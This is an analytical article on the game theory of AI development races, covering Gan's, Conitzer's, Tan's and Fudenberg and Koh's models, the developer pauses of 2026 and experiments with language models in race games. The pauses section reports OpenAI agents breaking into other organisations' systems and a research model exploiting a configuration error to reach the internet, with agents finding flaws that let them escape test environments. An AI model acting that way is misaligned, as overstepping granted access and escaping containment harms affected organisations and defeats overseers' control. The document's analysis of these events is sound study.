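Safety knowledge builds month by month, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer there, which adds risk. With the numbers Gan chose, the benefit of knowing more is larger than the added risk. Full-speed racing produces a cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole race) of 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three developers arrived one month later, the hazard would fall by about 0.083.

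A racing developer turns down that extra month because of what it would lose. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% of its payoff because money is worth more when it comes sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve. But each developer causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three could remove together. The developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, with N developers, it accepts the delay if:

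V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is how much the hazard falls if everyone delays by a month, and r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. The prize's share of the total value, π, is 0.5. The last term, κ, measures how much a head start improves the odds, and Gan sets it at 7.5% a month. A common rule giving all three developers the same research share would call for the delay whenever V was at least r. The prize would not affect this decision, because one of the developers wins it at any speed.

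| Conditions | Share spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it causes, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
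| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting 3.1% into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. That share depends on which change comes first. If each developer first has to count all the hazard it causes, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65%. The two causes multiply each other because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed. A law that made developers liable for all the damage they caused would therefore also weaken the incentive to race for the prize.

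Gan then let one developer slow down alone and worked out how the other two would respond.

| Research share of the developer that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three do the same | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A developer that almost stops its capability research lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. Most of that reduction comes from removing its own contribution, which would bring the risk down to about 61% even if its rivals kept racing at 50%. The rest comes from the rivals slowing down somewhat because they have one fewer serious competitor for the prize.

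By the lead calculation, one of Gan's developers stopping would not hold back the frontier at all, because they start level and L is zero. The two results differ because Gan assumes that each developer's models are a separate source of danger, while the lead calculation assumes that only the most capable model matters. If the lead calculation's assumption is closer to the truth, 27% is too optimistic.

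### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's working paper is unreviewed and presents its numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18-month race and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Removing the contest first then closes 69% of the gap, and the average over the two orders falls to 44%, so the prize is no longer the larger cause.

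The importance of the prize is also partly assumed. Gan had no data on how much a head start improves a developer's odds, so Gan assumed that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then set κ high enough to make them do so. The result shows that discounting and the shared hazard cannot by themselves explain such a fast race in this model, but it does not show that real developers race because of a prize. For some inputs, such as a race shorter than about 13 months or a full-speed risk below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour.

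With κ unchanged, the risk rises from 53% for two developers to 81% for four, because each extra competitor makes the others race harder. If all three developers put 25% of their computing power into safety research, they also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be about 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

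The model cannot represent a pause of a few weeks because its developers keep the same research share throughout, but its value for a month's delay allows a rough comparison. The risk would fall from 75% to about 72% if all three developers arrived six weeks later, and to about 74% if only one did and the others did not respond.

### What developers said about going first

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading developers wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing this automation. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company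 had helped shape the wording.

They were asking for a way to slow down, though some doubted that anyone should use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing down deliberately might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing a mechanism themselves before the government stepped in.

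Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the statement also fits a stag hunt, in which a voluntary mechanism like Schulman's could be enough. Amodei seems to doubt it would be, since he wrote in November that only a law could ensure everyone complied.

Two developers have made their precautions depend on their rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's similar Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

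Anthropic's change follows from the lead calculation, since a developer without a lead delays nothing by pausing. But a lead of a month and a half may never count as significant, in which case the condition for pausing would never be met. OpenAI's clause lets the least careful developer lower the standards of a more careful one. The effect of announcing such policies depends on the game. In a volunteer's dilemma, a developer that credibly refuses to act puts pressure on a rival to act instead, whereas in a stag hunt it gives the rival a reason to refuse as well.

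In September David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A refusal is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a developer that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down could still refuse to go first.

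### The pauses of 2026

By then OpenAI had already stopped some of its work, and more pauses followed.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
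| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor came out on 17 November |
| November to January | Anthropic | Training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

The August pause at OpenAI followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by being scored on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher security standards, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that by 18 August smaller training runs and tests were continuing while the largest run was on hold.

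In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) compared the situation that month to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He acknowledged that AI developers had no such formal agreement, so nothing prevented a rival from overtaking.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing these weaknesses, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models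 Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company barred internet access during frontier model training.

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests found problems with the model's safety and alignment, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It did sell a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

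Anthropic's delay in November came at an earlier stage, before pretraining, the long and expensive first phase in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model and that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

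### Volunteering or self-protection

Like safety research, a pause can be worth its cost to a developer for self-protection alone. Let s be the value of that protection, for instance from lawsuits or the theft of its models, and c the cost of the pause. The developer is volunteering only if s is less than c and its share of the benefit from reducing the danger to everyone makes up the difference.

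OpenAI's two training pauses look mostly like self-protection. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the company eventually notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Another escape could have brought lawsuits, criminal investigations or a government order to stop, so s was large. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause. The September pause also ended once OpenAI had repaired its own systems. A developer trying to buy time for everyone would have had a reason to stay paused until other companies or governments were ready.

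There is evidence on the other side. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so c was not trivial. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described the measures as part of a general tightening of standards as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach. But a company under investigation would want to say both things whether or not they were true.

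OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so the decision protected OpenAI's business as well as the public. But GPT-6 Astra already faced strong competition, and a company interested only in revenue might have released the new model with a warning.

Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for volunteering. The company had no recent incident to recover from, and according to the index it was in front, so it had the most to lose. The six-week delay was also about as long as the lead implied by Anthropic's score. This may be a coincidence, since a pretraining delay affects customers only months later, but a front-runner that wanted to hold back the frontier as far as it could alone would choose a delay of roughly that length.

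Even so, Anthropic had private reasons to wait. Some of the new safeguards make its models harder to steal. Waiting could also help it keep its researchers, without whom it would lose its lead. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September before his shares vested and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, which raised $81.3 billion, also made the delay easier to afford.

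Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The pauses of 2026 fit thezvi's reply that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice.

Some critics suspect that the campaign has a commercial motive. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that a race to build ever larger models at a cost of billions may not be a good sales pitch. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported a concern that a slowdown among the largest developers would strengthen their position just as others were trying to catch up. Sacks argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposed rules more easily than small ones.

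These arguments explain why a leading developer might want rules for everyone, but they explain a pause by one developer less well, because smaller rivals can use the time to catch up. A short pause might still be worthwhile as lobbying if it made the company's appeals for regulation more convincing. Anthropic announced its delay in the same essay in which Amodei proposed new laws, one of which would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A developer with a lead of a month and a half would fall behind if it were the only one to follow this rule.

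### What rivals gained

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, so its best public model remained GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic and Google overtook on some measures during the autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra then passed Google on the index but remained three points behind Anthropic. OpenAI charged 20% less for it than for the previous Astra, which may reflect stronger competition or just lower running costs.

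It is hard to know how much of this the pauses caused. The 11-day pause in September was too short to explain a three-point gap, since OpenAI's scores take about a month and a half to rise that much. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably mattered more, but nobody outside the company knows how it would have scored. Anthropic and Google had presumably begun work on their own models long before OpenAI's decision, so they might have overtaken it anyway. Index scores also don't show whether customers left.

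The August pauses probably gave rivals less of an advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back. They had no agreement, but the same incidents had alarmed both, and shared alarm can reduce the ground each company loses by pausing. In November Anthropic paused pretraining without OpenAI. Within hours of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but UA.News reports no matching delay in OpenAI's training. Anthropic had not restarted pretraining by the end of the first week of December, and any advantage its rivals gain will not show until the delayed model would have gone on sale.

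## When a catastrophe would hit everyone

A developer that keeps racing while its rivals slow down may win customers, but unlike a tax dodger who can still use the roads, it would also suffer from any catastrophe its model caused. If the damage were large enough, each developer might hold back for its own sake rather than rely on others' caution. Recent models of this situation reach opposite conclusions, largely because their assumptions differ about what a rival does when one player holds back.

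### Risks that add up and risks that overlap

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Participants at an October 2026 meeting on the subject, organised by the nonprofit FAR.AI, disagreed about whether the decision to start this process resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) used a two-player game in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* to work out when each side would be right.

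Each player, a company or a country, either goes ahead or holds back. Going ahead gives that player a benefit of 1 and causes both players expected damage of r each, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by how much each would lose. If each would lose 50 times the benefit, r is above 1 whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%. In the first version of the game the risks add up, so if both go ahead, each faces expected damage of 2r.

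| | B: go ahead | B: hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **A: go ahead** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A: hold back** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Going ahead changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so it is the dominant strategy when r is below 1. If both go ahead, each gets 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 each would get if both held back when r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1. At r = 3/4, for example, each player ends up with −1/2. When r is above 1, holding back is dominant, because a player that went ahead would lose more from the shared hazard than it gained.

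In the second version, the risks overlap fully, so two attempts are no more dangerous than one. This would be true if recursive self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which.

| | B: go ahead | B: hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **A: go ahead** | 1 − r, 1 − r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A: hold back** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

When r is below 1, both players go ahead and both gain. When r is above 1, the game is a stag hunt. A player should hold back if the other does, but if the other goes ahead, the danger exists anyway, so the player does better to go ahead too and get the benefit. The game is not a prisoner's dilemma at any value of r.

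Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one lit candle will burn down both halves. Neither neighbour would light candles if they lived there alone, but someone whose neighbour lights them anyway gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He finds it odd that the neighbours would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles, since not lighting them is the natural default. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours have always lit tiny, harmless candles, and one day the shops sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect each other to keep developing because everyone did so when the systems were less dangerous.

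He thinks the right model probably lies between the two extremes but does not work out the cases in between. The following extension is not in his article. Suppose two attempts cause expected damage of (1 + a)r, where a is 1 if the risks add up and 0 if they overlap fully. Going ahead then changes a player's payoff by 1 − r if the other holds back and by 1 − ar if the other goes ahead. If (1 + a)r is above 1, both players are better off when neither goes ahead than when both do.

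| a | Both go ahead and gain | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding back is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| 0.5 | r below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| 0.1 | r below 0.91 | 0.91 to 1 | 1 to 10 | r above 10 |
| 0 | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

The value of a depends on how often people expect an unsafe method of building AI to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a method may be unsafe and, if it is, causes a catastrophe in a fraction q of attempts. A second attempt adds danger only if the first would have gone well, so a equals 1 − q. Someone who thinks an unsafe method would cause a catastrophe every time should set a at 0 and expect a stag hunt whenever r is above 1. Someone who thinks it would do so one time in ten should set a at 0.9 and expect a stag hunt only when r is between 1 and 1.11, because holding back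 is dominant above that.

A larger catastrophe makes cooperation easier even in the stag hunt. With full overlap, a player should hold back if it thinks the other will hold back with a probability above 1/r. This threshold is 67% when r is 3/2 and 10% when r is 10.

Competition can bring the prisoner's dilemma back. Conitzer assumes that, apart from the risk, one player's success doesn't affect the other. He points out that a different assumption would not affect his argument, because each player's best choice would stay the same. But the players may then regret the result. If each player loses business worth 0.5 whenever its rival goes ahead, then with full overlap each gets 0.5 − r when both go ahead. For any r between 0.5 and 1, both still go ahead, even though both would be better off if neither did.

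### When losing is as bad as a catastrophe

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

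*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that all teams share the hazard equally, because a disaster leaves each of them with a payoff of 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

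Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable is ahead of the second by Δ. If it wins with safety s, the second team can expect s(1 − e). The second team could win instead by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and could then expect about s − Δ. It has no reason to do this as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no more than Δ/e. The leading team chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e:

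| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |

Fear of a shared disaster restrains a team only if it would prefer a rival's victory to the disaster. When enmity is 1, the second team has nothing to lose by taking risks, and the leader has to take risks too to stay ahead.

More competitors make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster averages 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Racing to the precipice* also reports that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other, which surprised the three researchers.

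A disaster that hits only careless teams can lead to a similar race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) builds on a model in which teams that skip safety precautions develop AI s times as fast but may lose everything they have gained. If the prize for finishing first is much larger than the income along the way, unsafe behaviour spreads and leaves everyone worse off when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). For teams that become 1.5 times as fast, this range is 33% to 78%. Extending the disaster to careful teams would hardly change the range, because a careful team that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose.

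### Why the size of the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe may make no difference at all to the decision to race. Two players compete to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

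- V is the value of the AI if it is safe.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each player.
- S is the follower's share of V, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following, and the player prefers to lead whenever V is above:

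I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. It does not contain D, so doubling the size of the catastrophe would not make either player more willing to wait. The survival threshold is the value above which the leader can expect a gain from deploying:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The survival threshold rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A player in this region deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more as the follower. The size of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. Tan's paper reverses the subtraction, which would give a negative size, but its conclusion that the region grows with D is correct.

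Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The last column shows the value above which the two players would gain in total.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Size of the suicide region | Threshold for a joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 50 | 112.5 |
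| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 | 512.5 |

If V is 30 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −20. If the loss would be 1,000, the expected payoffs are −186 and −200. Leading is better by 14 in both cases.

In Tan's account of nuclear deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. The expected loss from a failed strike lowers only the payoff from attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. In the AI race, by contrast, a player that waits is still exposed to its rival's system.

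Two remedies also follow from the formulas. One is to share the prize. If a catastrophe would cost each player 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% of V raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which the players gain in total. The other is to make the leader alone liable for an additional sum. To have the same effect, that sum must be twice what a catastrophe would cost each player. Tan wants the leader to put up the money in advance but accepts that nobody could cover global ruin. A smaller sum would still narrow the suicide region.

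Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race unless it led to such rules, because the players would mainly learn that D is larger than they had thought. But they could also learn that π, the chance that the AI is safe, is smaller, and π does not cancel. If their estimate of π fell from 80% to 40%, the preemption threshold would double from 12.5 to 25, because the prize would be less likely to appear. By this reasoning, evidence that a system will probably fail should slow a race more than evidence that a failure would do great damage.

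### When slowing down lowers the risk

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can choose any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Both firms face a risk of disaster only while the more capable one is ahead of safety research, and the risk may grow with the size of its lead. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

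The leading firm can therefore lower the risk to itself by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. The rival then faces the same choice, since it would be the one developing more dangerous systems.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader eventually waits. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, both advance at speed g.

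A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β. Suppose the hazard, or risk of disaster per unit of time, is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is worthwhile for them only if the hazard is lower than that. A leader whose rival will race regardless has a different calculation. By slowing to speed g it gives up (1 − g)α in growth, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three regions:

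| Hazard | Which strategy can be an equilibrium | Example: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

When the hazard grows with distance, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing equally profitable. Faster safety research lowers both limits, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. If g were 0.9 in the example, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

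The middle region is a stag hunt. With an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level with safety research would each get 0.40 if both paced and 0.34 if both raced, measured against their initial profits, but neither can get the better result alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small advantage would get 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, if its rival kept racing after catching up.

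In the lowest region, both firms make more money by racing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma there either. Their interests conflict with everyone else's, because they count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

When safety research is far behind, even firms that follow the pacing strategy race despite a high hazard. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so the firms would have to give up growth for a long time while still exposed to the danger. The model assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but in practice developers fund much of it, and each may leave the funding to the others.

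### Hidden capabilities

Rivals may not know how capable a developer's unreleased models are. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh added a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the new capability is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor risk.

A firm that secretly goes at full speed while its rival keeps to speed g gains a hidden lead of (1 − g)L. When the rival finds out, it can retaliate by racing, but the cheat keeps its lead. In the middle region, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Putting a constant hazard and the earlier example's values into Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with a discount rate of 3, gives these limits:

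| Hazard | Longest delay that pacing survives | Hidden lead after that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The delays cannot be converted into months, because one unit of time is however long a racing firm takes to raise its capability by 1. How they vary with the hazard is more informative. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing leaves the firms only slightly better off, and a brief period of secrecy is enough to make cheating worthwhile. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can survive any delay.

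If the delay is longer than the limit, both firms would still prefer that both pace, but each would gain by cheating, so secrecy turns the stag hunt into something very like a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as the research organisation METR, could help by revealing progress before deployment.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In their race, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other. Information then helps a runner-up work out how much safety it must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Openness about internal AI models is therefore more likely to help if developers can respond to it quickly.

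### Whether the rival would stop too

In both Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, a catastrophe would hurt both players, so the shared hazard does not explain why their conclusions differ. In Tan's model, a player that waits becomes the follower, and its rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous, so waiting does not lower the risk. Similarly, in Conitzer's second table, if the other player goes ahead, going ahead too is better by 1 however large r is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's restraint lowers the risk immediately, and the risk may stay low because the rival has its own reason to stop when it catches up.

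Tan defends the assumption by pointing out that the race is already under way, so a player should expect its rival to speed up. In an earlier RAND Corporation model, where two states choose before a race begins, restraint can be stable if the risk is large enough.

A small change to Tan's model shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose there is a chance x that the rival will also hold back if the player does, leaving both with 0, and that the follower otherwise gets nothing but the risk. Holding back is then worth −(1 − x)(1 − π)D, and the player should deploy only if V is above:

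(I + x(1 − π)D) / π

With the same deployment cost of 10 and an 80% chance that the AI is safe, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival also holds back | Threshold if a catastrophe costs 100 | Threshold if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 12.75 | 15 |
| 10% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 100% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if the player is certain that its rival will deploy. Otherwise, a larger loss makes waiting more attractive, and even a slight chance that the rival will also wait can have a large effect. If the loss would be 1,000, a 10% chance that the rival will wait triples the threshold.

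More rivals make x smaller, as in the minimum-effort game, because every one of them has to hold back. For a company that cares only about money, D can't exceed what the company is worth, however terrible the catastrophe.

The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence that x is above zero for American developers. But they were short and followed similar incidents, so they are weak evidence that either company would give up a decisive lead because the other had done so.

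### People and language models in a race game

The experiment closest to an AI race left out the shared hazard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put about 340 people in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, for example 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

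The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they tied. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings but leave the loser's untouched. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe. People were more likely to choose it if they were falling behind or if the other player had just chosen it, which nearly doubled the odds. The researchers had not planned to test for these two effects, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

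The rules may help explain why the maximum mattered so little, because they let a player gain a lot from a narrow lead with little added risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe get 59 each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum of 90%, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so that player's expected payoff is about 99.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared their choices with those of 340 of the human players. Each model raced only against itself and provided 60 sequences of choices.

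| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People varied more than any of the models. A computer program sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, and the people produced all eleven. 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three cautious patterns. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its sequences fit no common pattern.

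The best predictor of a player's choices also varied. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the other player's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the distance between the two players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. A model's average rate of unsafe choices therefore does not show how it would respond to a rival that slowed down.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but could work out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. When letters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", its choices could depend on which letter stood for which word. More capable models may do better, but their choices are weak evidence of how they would weigh a real risk.

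*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment in which five language models played a collective-risk dilemma. In this game, players give money towards a common target, and if the group falls short, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever everyone has kept. The table shows how much the models lost compared with the best possible result, at three probabilities of catastrophe.

| Model | No chance of catastrophe | 50% chance | Certain catastrophe |
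|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 47% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 94% | 68% | 99.5% |

Some of these losses come from giving too much. When there was no chance of a catastrophe, the best choice was to give nothing, yet only GPT-5.6 Luna lost nothing. Gemini's results fit players who always gave half their money, which was wasteful when there was no danger and exactly right when the danger was high. Qwen's results fit players who gave about 45% whatever the probability of a catastrophe, although the target required 50%. They gave almost enough to prevent the catastrophe, and they lost everything when it was certain to follow a missed target.

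## Disagreement about what helps, and divided players

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that the players agree on which act would protect them and differ only over who should perform it. The people who make decisions about AI also disagree about which act would help. Dario Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up, while President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A developer may hold a model back, or release one early, in the belief that this helps everyone, and end up harming the group instead.

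### The unilateralist's curse

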